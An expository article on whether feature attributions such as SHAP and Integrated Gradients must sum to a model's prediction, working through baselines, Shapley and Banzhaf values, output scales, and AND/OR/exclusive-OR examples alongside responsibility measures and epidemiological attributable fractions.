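# Whether Feature Attributions Must Sum to the Prediction in Non-Linear Models

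## What a feature attribution is, and why it sums exactly in a weighted sum

A feature attribution is a number that an explanation method assigns to one input of a predictive model to describe that input's part in a single prediction. A feature is an input, such as the income on a loan application, a word in a review, or a pixel in a photograph. The most popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are designed so that the attributions add up to the prediction minus some reference value, a requirement called completeness.

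A model with two inputs between 0 and 1 computes y = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂. When x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.8, it returns 0.77. If both inputs average 0.5 over the comparison cases, the average output is also 0.5. The usual attribution chart starts at 0.5 and draws one bar per input. The bar for x₁ is 0.06 long and ends at 0.56, and the bar for x₂ is 0.21 long and ends at 0.77, so the two bars account for the full difference between the average output and the prediction.

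Someone who looks at this chart will probably read each bar as how much that input contributed to the result, and for this model that is correct. For many other models, no such amounts exist. If a bank approves a loan when an applicant meets either of two criteria, an applicant who meets both would have been approved on either one alone. A method whose numbers must sum to that one approval has to divide it between the two criteria somehow. People disagree about whether it should. This section starts with why a weighted sum avoids the problem.

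### Baselines and value functions

An attribution compares a prediction with something, and the baseline is that something: a reference input, or a whole distribution of inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives the formal version of completeness. For a model f, a case x and a baseline distribution, the attributions φ₁ to φ_d of the d inputs must satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)],

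where E[f(X)] is the model's average output when X comes from the baseline distribution. With a single reference input x′ the right-hand side is just f(x) − f(x′).

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the different names for this property to separate traditions. Game theorists call it efficiency, and the SHAP literature calls it local accuracy. In DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, it is called "summation-to-delta". Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a quantity backwards through a network, has a conservation rule at every layer that implies completeness for the inputs.

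*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that requiring attributions to sum to the prediction itself, with no baseline, leads to a contradiction. For example, a model might return 5 whatever its inputs are. No input affects the output, so any sensible method gives each input an attribution of zero. The attributions then sum to 0, and the 5 has to come from a separate term, such as a baseline.

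The choice of baseline can change the scores a great deal, even in a linear model. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, work through a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs and all zeros as the baseline. For a male case, gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code "male" as 0, and −10 if they code it as 1. The model and the man are the same under both codings, but the zero baseline represents a different gender. Using the average input as the baseline removes the effect of the coding, although the average of a yes/no variable is a value that no real case has.

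Most methods depend on what the model would return if it had only some of its inputs, but an ordinary model cannot run with inputs missing. These methods therefore need a value function v(S), a rule that defines the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The simplest rule fills in the missing inputs from a single reference input. The marginal rule, also called interventional, fills them in with values from many reference cases and averages the outputs, ignoring any link between the known and missing inputs. The conditional rule averages only over values that are plausible given the known inputs.

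Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much the choice of rule matters with a toy hiring model for a removals firm. The model recommends every man and no woman. Of the applicants, 90 per cent are men, and all the good lifters are men. A man who lifts well gets a score of 1 against an average of 0.9, so the attributions must sum to 0.1. The marginal rule attributes all of this to being male and none to lifting. The conditional rule attributes 0.05 to each, even though the model doesn't use lifting, because anyone who learns that an applicant lifts well can infer that the applicant is a man. Both rules satisfy completeness, so we can't use it to choose between them, but the conditional result would badly mislead someone checking the model for sex discrimination. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, make a case for the conditional rule because it can expose a model that relies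 on a protected characteristic through other inputs that correlate with it.

### The additive explanation model

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. Give each input i a switch z′ᵢ, which is 1 when the input has its actual value and 0 when it is absent. The explanation model is then

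g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M,

with M the number of switches. The offset φ₀ is the output with everything switched off, and φᵢ is what g adds when input i comes on. Lundberg and Lee found that six existing methods, LIME and DeepLIFT among them, all produce explanations of this form. They differ in how they find the φ's.

LIME finds them by regression. It generates many on/off patterns of the inputs, converts each pattern into a form the model can process (for a text, the text without the switched-off words; for an image, the image with some patches averaged out), and records the model's output. Then it fits g to those outputs by least squares, giving more weight to patterns close to the original case and penalising complicated explanations. This procedure does not guarantee that g matches the prediction exactly. Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, ran a standard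 LIME package on the weighted sum above, with x₁ at 0.7 and x₂ at 0.8, and got 0.040 and 0.331. These add up to 0.371, but the gap to explain is 0.27. Främling could not tell what reference level the package was using.

Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties. Local accuracy is the same as completeness, and requires g to equal the prediction when every switch is on. Missingness requires an input that is absent from the original case to get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same, whichever other inputs are present, its attribution does not fall. Once we choose how to fill in absent inputs, the Shapley values are the only set of φ's with all three properties.

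They also show that LIME's regression recovers these values if one replaces its weights. A pattern with |z′| switches on, out of M, gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|)],

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of patterns with that many switches on. This is Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite in two places, when every switch is off and when every switch is on, which forces the fitted model through both of those points. Completeness is therefore a guarantee about the two ends. It tells us nothing about how well g matches the model on the patterns in between, where some inputs are present and others are not.

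### The Shapley formula and the proof of the sum

Lloyd Shapley's formula dates from 1953 and comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a firm whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up, and which has to decide how much of the profit each one deserves. In a model the inputs are the players and v(S) is the payoff. The Shapley value of input i is

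φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is the input's marginal contribution to S. The first is a probability: put the d inputs in a random order, and it is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is an input's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the inputs can arrive.

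In any one order, adding the first input changes the value from v(∅), the value with nothing known, to v of that input alone. Adding the second changes it to v of the first two, and so on until all the inputs are in. Each input's contribution is the change it makes, so when the contributions are added, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving v(all) − v(∅). This holds in each of the d! orders, and therefore in their average. Since v(all) is the prediction and v(∅) is the baseline output, this is completeness.

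For the weighted sum there are only four values to compute:

| Inputs known | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| x₁ only | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.56 |
| x₂ only | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.71 |
| both | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.77 |

x₁ adds 0.06 and x₂ adds 0.21 whichever comes first, so averaging over the two orders leaves these amounts unchanged. In a linear model, the attribution of an input is its weight times its difference from its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), which here gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for x₁ and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for x₂.

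(Anyone who checks this against Lundberg and Lee should know of a slip there. Their corollary for linear models prints the offset φ₀ as the model's constant term b. It should be the average output, b plus the weighted averages of the inputs. In this example b is 0, and 0 + 0.06 + 0.21 falls short of the prediction by 0.5.)

Software often samples the orders because their number grows very quickly with the number of inputs, and the sum may then be slightly off. Främling's run of a sampling package gave 0.065 and 0.208 for this case, which total 0.273 instead of 0.27. Chen and colleagues point out that an estimator that goes through each sampled order in full keeps the sum exact even with few samples, as does Kernel SHAP. With other estimators, one can spread the remaining gap evenly over the inputs afterwards.

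Efficiency is one of four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two inputs that always contribute equally. The dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for an input that never contributes. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two games to be the same weighted sum of the attributions for each game. Sarpong and Commey summarise the argument that only one formula satisfies all four. The argument also shows how the axioms treat an interaction, which is the part of an output that no sum of functions of single inputs can express.

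The Shapley value can be derived from simple games whose value is 1 if every input in some set T is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, the dummy axiom gives zero to every input outside T. Symmetry makes the shares inside T equal, and efficiency makes them sum to 1, so each member gets 1/|T|. Every value function is a weighted sum of these games. The weight on T, which economists call the Harsanyi dividend, is the value of T beyond what its smaller subsets already contribute. By linearity, an input's Shapley value is its own dividend, plus half of each dividend it shares with one other input, a third of each it shares with two others, and so on.

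In the worked example, the dividend of x₁ is 0.06, the dividend of x₂ is 0.21, and their joint dividend is 0.77 − 0.56 − 0.71 + 0.50 = 0. The contestable part of the formula is its equal division of joint dividends, which has no effect in a weighted sum because the joint dividends are all zero.

### Additive and non-additive models

The model doesn't have to be linear for this to hold. Take f = x₁² + sin x₂, which is non-linear in both inputs, and compare x₁ = 2 and x₂ = π/2 with the baseline x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The prediction is 5 and the baseline output is 1. Moving x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 3 and moving x₂ from 0 to π/2 adds 1, regardless of the other input's value, so the order again makes no difference. The attributions are therefore 3 and 1, which sum to the difference of 4.

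The same is true of any additive model, which is a sum of functions that each take one input. Input i contributes its function's value at the actual input minus the value at the reference input or, if the baseline is a distribution, minus the function's average over that distribution. This contribution equals the leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when one input returns to its baseline and the others stay fixed. The explanation model g also matches the value function on every on/off pattern, including all on and all off. Statisticians call these models generalized additive models. They are used in practice, and on tabular data, versions with a few interactions between inputs are often nearly as accurate as much more complex models.

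Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that for any additive model, Shapley values under the marginal rule recover the model's one-input functions exactly, up to constants, however strongly the inputs depend on one another in the data. This result depends on using the marginal rule. *Shapley Sets* (2023) distinguishes an interaction in the model, as in X₁ + 2X₂X₃, from an interaction in the data, as in the plain sum X₁ + X₂ + X₃ when X₂ is a multiple of X₃. Under the conditional rule, an interaction in the data also creates an effect to be divided among the inputs. This happened to the lifters in the hiring example, even though the model used only one input and was therefore additive.

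A term that depends on two inputs together breaks the exact split between inputs. With f = x₁x₂, both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, the first input added contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of one half. The same thing happens with logical rules such as "approve if A and B". Lundberg and Lee write that the order of the inputs matters when the model is non-linear or the inputs are not independent. This is safe as a warning, but the non-linearity condition is too broad, since many non-linear models are additive.

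A product of many inputs shows the weakness more clearly. Suppose the inputs are independent and each averages zero. The expected product is zero unless all d inputs are known, so only the complete set has a dividend, and every input gets f(x)/d. An input of 10 and an input of 0.1 therefore receive the same score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses this result to argue that the Shapley value has limited meaning for non-additive models, even when independence makes the marginal and conditional rules agree. The paper grants that the requirement to sum is useful for additive models, and that attributions from games would reveal little about such models without it. The equal scores could be defended on the grounds that setting either input to zero makes the whole product zero, but they would then measure how indispensable each input is,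 and reading them as amounts would be a mistake.

One can measure how far a model is from additive, but *Beyond Additivity* (2025) notes that users of Shapley methods rarely check the additive structure that the methods assume. Bordt and von Luxburg examined a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts income, and found that it relied on interactions among many inputs at once. The bars in an attribution chart of that forest sum exactly, but a good part of their length consists of shares of joint terms.

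### The scale on which the numbers sum

Whether a model is additive also depends on which of its outputs we explain. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of a "yes" in a yes/no question, first computes a weighted sum of the inputs. This sum is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which an S-shaped curve then converts into p. The model is therefore a weighted sum on the log-odds scale, where everything above applies, but not on the probability scale.

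*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models without access to their internal log-odds, gives an example of the compression. Removing one of two cues that both support a prediction may lower the log-odds from +4.5 to +2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. To see the effect on attributions, we can assume that the model is additive in log-odds and that the other cue is also worth 1.7. Removing both cues then leaves log-odds of +1.1, a probability of 0.75. In log-odds, each cue contributes 1.7 regardless of order. In probability, the first cue added contributes 0.19 and the second 0.05, so each has a Shapley value of 0.12. The cues therefore interact substantially in probability, even though they don't interact in log-odds.

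*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compares feature attributions for three outputs of a model: the underlying weighted sum, the probability, and the final decision to accept or reject. It does this for logistic regression and for the probit model, which uses the normal distribution's curve in place of the logistic one. The inputs are two independent, normally distributed variables with mean zero, each with a slope of 1. For the weighted sum, each attribution equals the input's value. For the probability and the decision, an attribution also depends on the other input and on how widely both inputs vary.

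Their formulas can give an input credit even when its value is exactly average. Take a probit model with an intercept of 1 and inputs with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and consider a case that is average in both. On the scale of the weighted sum, both attributions are zero. On the probability scale they are about 0.135 and 0.048, which sum to the gap between this case's probability of 0.841 and the average of 0.658. This happens because knowing an input narrows the spread of possible values of the weighted sum. With a positive intercept, most cases lie where the probability curve flattens towards 1, and there a narrower spread raises the expected probability. For the accept/reject output, the attributions also jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. Kumar and Chandran find cases where the sign of an input's attribution,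 or which input matters most, depends on which of the three outputs is explained. They conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

The disagreement also appears in practice. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that switching the explanation from log-odds to probabilities changed the ranking of important inputs.

A common recommendation is to explain the log-odds rather than the probability. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) calls this the natural solution wherever it is available, because probabilities are inherently non-additive. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that for a two-class naive Bayes classifier, which adds up one log-odds contribution per input, the Shapley values equal those contributions up to a shift that is the same for every case.

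For more flexible models, log-odds are just another scale. The 2026 audit fitted Kernel SHAP to both log-odds and probabilities, then checked how well the additive explanation, g, matched the model's outputs when only some of the words were present. On one set of questions about pairs of sentences, g captured a median share of the variation of 0.333 for log-odds and 0.028 for probabilities, though these figures aren't directly comparable because they have different targets. Both sets of attributions summed as required, but g matched the model only when all or none of the words were present and missed most of the variation in between.

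*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out a further choice within the log-odds scale. An analyst can average the log-odds directly, or average the probabilities and then convert to log-odds, and the results differ. If the missing inputs leave a borrower's log-odds of default at 0 or 4 with equal chance, the first method gives 2 and the second gives about 1.05. Two analysts who both say they explain log-odds can therefore produce different attributions, each of them complete.

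Exactness is a poor reason to choose a scale that nobody asked about. In Kumar and Chandran's example, a bank may use the probability to forecast its losses and use the decision to reject applicants. An applicant who asks why they were rejected is asking about the decision, where the split is not exact.

### Weights and contributions

Even in a weighted sum, an attribution measures only one of the things people want to know about an input. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) separates two quantities that the literature often confuses. Importance is how much an input can change the outcome compared with the other inputs, and in a linear model it is the weight. Influence, which Shapley values measure, is the input's contribution relative to a baseline.

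The running example can be read as Främling's illustration, a student's grade average. Let x₁ and x₂ be the student's grades in two courses, as fractions of full marks, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 for the credits each course carries. The second course therefore counts for more than twice as much as the first. The student has grades of 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.77. According to Främling, this calculation contains no influence until someone brings in a group of other students for comparison. With classmates who average 0.5 in both courses, the second course contributes +0.21. With the student's grades, credits and average unchanged, it would contribute nothing if the classmates had averaged 0.8 in it, and −0.07 if they had averaged 0.9.

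A student with 0.5 in both courses, among classmates who also average 0.5 in each course, gets two attributions of zero. Främling (2022) counts this as a failure because the method produces no explanation. That seems too harsh, since the attributions are meant to explain why the student's average differs from the class's, and here it does not differ. Attributions that total zero can still show how each course contributed. A student with 0.85 and 0.35 also averages 0.5, but gets attributions of +0.105 and −0.105. The complaint is fair, though, against anyone who takes the zeros to mean that the courses do not matter, since raising the second grade by 0.1 would still raise the average by 0.07.

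The software can worsen or hide that misreading. In Främling's test at this point, the sampling package returned 0.007 and −0.021 when both values should have been zero, and its bar chart scaled the axis so that this noise looked like an explanation.

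## Two inputs joined by AND, OR and exclusive OR

Logic functions are the smallest models in which the exact split fails. AND returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR returns 1 if at least one is. If both inputs are 1 and the baseline sets both to 0, AND and OR each return 1 for the case and 0 for the baseline, so complete attributions must sum to the difference of 1.

An input is necessary if changing it alone would alter the outcome, and sufficient if its present value fixes the outcome whatever the other input is. Each input is necessary but not sufficient under AND, and sufficient but not necessary under OR.

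The table shows three scores for x₁, and the scores for x₂ are the same. The last row is the average of the two inputs, which is a weighted sum.

| Function | Added alone to the baseline | Removed from the full case (leave-one-out) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Plain average, (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With two inputs there are only two orders, so the Shapley value is the mean of the two columns before it. AND and OR have 0 and 1 in those columns in opposite places, so both average to 1/2. The plain average also gives 1/2, but an input actually adds 1/2 only in the plain average. Anyone who sees two bars of 1/2 can't tell whether the outcome needed both inputs, would have followed from either, or came half from each.

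Either of the first two columns would distinguish the functions, but neither gives complete attributions. The leave-one-out scores of the two inputs total 2 for AND and 0 for OR, while the scores for inputs added alone total 0 for AND and 2 for OR.

The problem gets worse with more inputs. In any order, the input that arrives last gets all the credit in an AND, and the one that arrives first gets it in an OR. Each of n inputs has a 1/n chance of arriving first and the same chance of arriving last, so its average credit is 1/n in both functions. In an OR of ten inputs, each gets 0.1, and adding an eleventh lowers that to about 0.09, even though any one of them is still enough to secure the outcome alone.

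### Random inputs as the baseline

AND and OR get different scores if the baseline is random. Let each input be 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other. AND then averages 1/4, which rises to 1/2 once we know one input is 1, and to 1 once we know both are. Each input gets ½ × (1/2 − 1/4) + ½ × (1 − 1/2) = 3/8. OR averages 3/4 and reaches 1 once we know one input is 1, so each input gets ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × 0 = 1/8.

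The attributions total 3/4 for AND and 1/4 for OR, which is the output of 1 minus the average output in each case. The total is larger for AND because AND outputs 1 less often. Completeness fixes the total and symmetry splits it equally between the two inputs, so the inputs' roles don't otherwise affect the numbers.

Someone who knew that both inputs were fair coin flips, and that the rule was either AND or OR, could infer the rule from an attribution of 3/8 or 1/8. Without that knowledge, the inference fails. Suppose each input is 1 with probability 0.6 under an AND rule and 0.2 under an OR rule. Both rules then return 1 with probability 0.36, and each input gets 0.32 under either rule.

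### How each score treats the joint term

Written as sums, the two functions are

AND = x₁x₂ and OR = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

With the zero baseline, the coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends from the derivation of the Shapley formula. AND has dividends of 0 for each single input and 1 for the pair. OR has dividends of 1 for each single input and −1 for the pair, because once one input is 1, changing the other from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output.

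All three scores in the table start from an input's own dividend and differ only in how much of the joint dividend they add. The score from adding the input alone to the baseline includes none of it, the Shapley value includes half, and the leave-one-out score includes all of it. In that order, the scores are 0, 1/2 and 1 for AND, and 1, 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and 1 − 1 = 0 for OR.

Complete attributions give the same scores for AND and OR here because symmetry and the requirement to sum together force an equal split of the joint dividend. If each input receives its own dividend plus a fraction α of the joint one, the two scores together contain the joint dividend 2α times. They add up to the right total only if α is 1/2 or the joint dividend is zero. An uneven division, such as 0.3 to one input and 0.7 to the other, would also add up, but symmetry excludes it.

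The same calculation gives the 1/n for functions with more inputs. An OR of three inputs is the sum of the single terms, minus the three pair terms, plus the triple term. Each input gets 1 for its own term, loses 1/2 for each of its two pairs and gains 1/3 from the triple, which leaves 1/3.

### Exclusive OR

Exclusive OR returns 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and can be written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. When both inputs are 1, it returns 0, the same as at the baseline. Each input's Shapley value is 1 − 1 = 0, because it gets 1 from its own term and −1 from half of the −2x₁x₂ term.

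An input that the model ignores would also get 0, but here changing either input alone turns the output from 0 to 1, so both are necessary for the result. The leave-one-out scores are −1 each. The Shapley values are 0 because adding an input first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers it by 1. With fair coin flips as the baseline, they would be −1/4 each, because the output of 0 is below the average of 1/2.

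A zero baseline can also give a score of 0 to an input that matters. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, exclusive OR returns 1, and the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But x₂ is also necessary for this output, since changing it to 1 would make the output 0. Its score is 0 because its actual value equals its baseline value, so adding it never changes the output, whatever the order. Its leave-one-out score is 0 for the same reason. With the coin-flip baseline, each input gets a Shapley value of 1/4.

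### Scores that need not sum

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of weighted voting, averages an input's marginal contributions as the Shapley value does but gives every set of other inputs the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. Take three inputs that are all 1 and a majority rule, which returns 1 if at least two of them are. There are four sets of other inputs that a given input can join. It changes the result when it joins exactly one other, which happens in two of the four, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2. The three values total 3/2, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each and total 1.

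The Banzhaf value gives up completeness but still does not distinguish AND from OR. For two inputs, its weights are the same as the Shapley weights, so each input again gets 1/2 under both functions. For three inputs, each gets 1/4 under both functions, for a total of 3/4. The attributions match because the Banzhaf value still gives the same weight to an input joining early as to one joining late.

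Database researchers have faced the same choice of scores. A query that checks whether any matching record exists is an OR over the records, and a query that requires two linked records is an AND. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) describes several scores for a record's part in a yes/no answer. One of them, the causal effect, is the difference between the expected answer with the record and without it when the other records are deleted at random. If each record is equally likely to be kept or deleted, this is the Banzhaf value, so it would also give 1/2 per record in both kinds of query.

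Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compare the scores more systematically in *Dimensions of Power*, working out which properties each one satisfies. They include the Owen value, which applies the Shapley formula first between groups of inputs and then within each group. The table gives their results for scores of single inputs.

| Score | Sums to the total | Treats equivalent inputs alike | Sign matches the effect of removal | Equals the effect of removal |
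|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | always | yes |
| Shapley | yes | yes | only guaranteed if every added input raises the value | no |
| Banzhaf | no | yes | only guaranteed if every added input raises the value | no |
| Owen | yes | no | only guaranteed if every added input raises the value | no |

The guarantee in the fourth column doesn't apply to AND or OR, because adding an input sometimes leaves the value of each function unchanged. AND still passes, but OR fails because its Shapley values are positive even though removing either input alone has no effect.

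OR also shows that no attribution method can always give scores that both match the sign of each input's removal effect and sum to the prediction. Matching the sign requires a score of 0 for both OR inputs, but the scores must sum to 1.

The leave-one-out scores for OR are both zero. They are accurate about removal, since removing either input alone leaves the outcome unchanged, but they don't explain the outcome and suggest that nothing brought it about. Naudot and colleagues' success principle rules this out by requiring at least one non-zero score unless the value function is zero throughout. The Shapley and Banzhaf values satisfy this principle whenever adding inputs never lowers the value, which covers AND and OR but not exclusive OR. This is a point in favour of the Shapley value, because a reader of its scores would at least learn that both inputs had something to do with the outcome.

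Completeness does no harm in the Υ value, another score in the same paper, which attributes the output to the number of inputs present. Its two numbers are the average change in output when the first input is added and the average change when the second is added. They are 0 and 1 for AND, 1 and 0 for OR, and 1 and −1 for exclusive OR, so they sum as required and distinguish all three functions. However, they don't refer to any particular input, so an applicant, for example, couldn't use them to find out which criterion counted.

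### Whether an equal split is a fair convention

The usual defence of equal shares relies on completeness and symmetry, which Naudot and colleagues count among the basic expectations of an attribution. If two inputs are interchangeable, half each is the only division that meets both. This is hard to fault in game theory, where two partners who are each indispensable to a deal can't both take the entire profit, because it can be paid out only once.

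Explanations don't have to divide a fixed total in this way. Both x₁ and x₂ can be necessary for the outcome, and the need for one doesn't reduce the need for the other. An equal split is a fair way to divide a payoff, but its fairness doesn't help someone find out whether an input was needed.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* directs its mathematical criticism at a different axiom, linearity, which it calls additivity. The paper quotes a game theory textbook that describes this axiom as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". To show what the axiom does, the paper drops it and constructs a cruder rule that gives nothing to inputs that never contribute and divides the total equally among the others. In the weighted sum 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ from the previous section, this rule would replace the attributions of 0.06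 and 0.21 with 0.135 each, which still add up to 0.27 but no longer reflect the weights.

The paper considers Shapley values no better a guide to the effect of changing an input in non-additive models than this crude rule is in linear ones. For AND and OR this is exactly right, since the rule and the Shapley formula both give each input half of the total. Completeness and symmetry already determine that split, so linearity isn't responsible for it.

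The paper also gives the example of a beetle species that grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it carries mutation M₁ or M₂. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. They would therefore cite the temperature, which every long-winged beetle needed, even if they knew which mutation was involved. According to the paper, splitting the prediction among the temperature and the two mutations fundamentally conflicts with this preference.

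The Shapley value does better here than that suggests, at least for a beetle with both mutations. If the baseline has everything absent, adding the temperature produces the outcome unless it is added first, so the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. This ranking agrees with Lipton's. For a beetle with only one mutation, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, which is also defensible because this beetle needed both.

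A different rule gives the same scores. Suppose long wings need either the right temperature or both mutations. The temperature is then sufficient and no longer necessary, but the Shapley values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Reversing the orders explains this too. If we swap the ANDs and ORs in such a rule, the input that completes the outcome in one order completes it in the reverse order under the new rule. We therefore can't tell from a score of 2/3 whether every long-winged beetle needed the condition or many could have done without it.

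*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) explains how necessity and sufficiency enter the Shapley formula. The value function v(S) measures sufficiency, meaning how far the inputs in S secure the output while the rest vary. An input's Shapley value is therefore its average contribution to the sufficiency of a random set. Necessity enters only at the last step, when the input joins all the others, and the Shapley value averages this step with the earlier ones. The paper recommends reporting necessary and sufficient factors directly.

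Sets of inputs can distinguish AND from OR without numerical scores. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set sufficient if keeping it preserves the model's output, and necessary if removing or perturbing it leaves the output uninformative. Two related terms are stricter. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of inputs whose present values guarantee the outcome, and a contrastive explanation is a smallest set that could alter the outcome if changed. The complete list for AND has one abductive explanation, containing both inputs, and two contrastive explanations, containing one input each. The complete list for OR has two abductive explanations, containing one input each, and one contrastive explanation, containing both.

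A method that returns only one smallest sufficient set for an OR can mislead, because it names x₁ and leaves out x₂, which contributed equally. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) shows that Shapley methods and methods based on smallest sufficient sets have different ground truths even for trivial models, though this usually goes unstated. It also shows that in some cases neither unambiguously reflects how a model reached its decision.

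### Degree of responsibility

A single number per input can separate AND from OR if the numbers don't have to sum to the prediction. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern compare two elections with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporting votes was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was decisive, but it would be odd to conclude that no vote had anything to do with the victory. They define an input's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on that input. An input that is not a cause gets 0.

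In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each supporter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, k is 5 because five others must change sides first, so each voter has degree 1/6. The degrees sum to 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second. For AND, each input has degree 1 because the outcome already depends on it. For OR, the outcome depends on an input only after the other is switched off, so each has degree 1/2.

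For an OR of n inputs, each input's degree of responsibility is 1/n, the same as its Shapley value. Chockler and Halpern point out that the degree can measure fault tolerance. If every component has degree 1/3, the system survives the failure of any two. Shapley values can't be read this way, because each component in an AND of three also gets 1/3, but a single failure brings that system down.

The beetle example shows what the degree of responsibility captures and what it misses. The scores below are for a beetle with the right temperature and both mutations.

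| Rule | Input | Added alone | Removed | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| temperature AND (M₁ OR M₂) | temperature | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| | each mutation | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| temperature OR (M₁ AND M₂) | temperature | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| | each mutation | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

A degree of 1 correctly marks the temperature as necessary under the first rule. Under the second, all three inputs get 1/2, even though the temperature suffices alone and a mutation doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) finds the same weakness in an example with three players, where one player belongs to both of the pairs that can change the outcome but gets no more than the others. It proposes a Shapley-type value instead, which takes every such group into account. It also notes that the degree of responsibility is meant for comparisons across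 models, while a Shapley-type value compares the players within one model. It makes sense to read the halves for AND and OR in the second way. They correctly show that x₁ and x₂ are equals in each function, but comparing a half from one function with a half from the other misuses them.

Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. This is some evidence for the ordering of the scores, and weaker evidence for their exact sizes.

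Its results also depend on how much of the process the model includes. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either throw would shatter it. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, this is an OR, and each throw has degree 1/2. If the model also records that Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's throw is no longer a cause and its degree drops to 0. Suzy's becomes 1, or stays at 1/2 if we rule out the odd possibility that Billy throws and misses. A Shapley value computed from inputs and outputs alone can't reflect such a difference. For example, it is the same for a program that checks x₁ first, and looks at x₂ only if x₁ is 0, as for one that always checks both, because the two programs compute the same function.

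Contextual importance, a method that a later section describes, also gives up the requirement to sum and separates AND from OR.

### Totals above 100 per cent in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long worked with shares that add up to more than 100 per cent. The attributable fraction of an exposure is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it, which makes it a leave-one-out score. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would fall from 12 to 3, so 75 per cent of its cases are attributable to smoking. Without alcohol, it would fall to 4, so 67 per cent are attributable to alcohol.

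The sum is 142 per cent because cases that needed both exposures count twice. Rothman and Greenland regard this as entirely proper and note that such a sum has no upper limit. They also describe the mistake of expecting it to stop at 100. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in a paper that up to 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left far less than 40 per cent to be explained. That argument was invalid because one case can have several causes, though the estimate may well have been too high.

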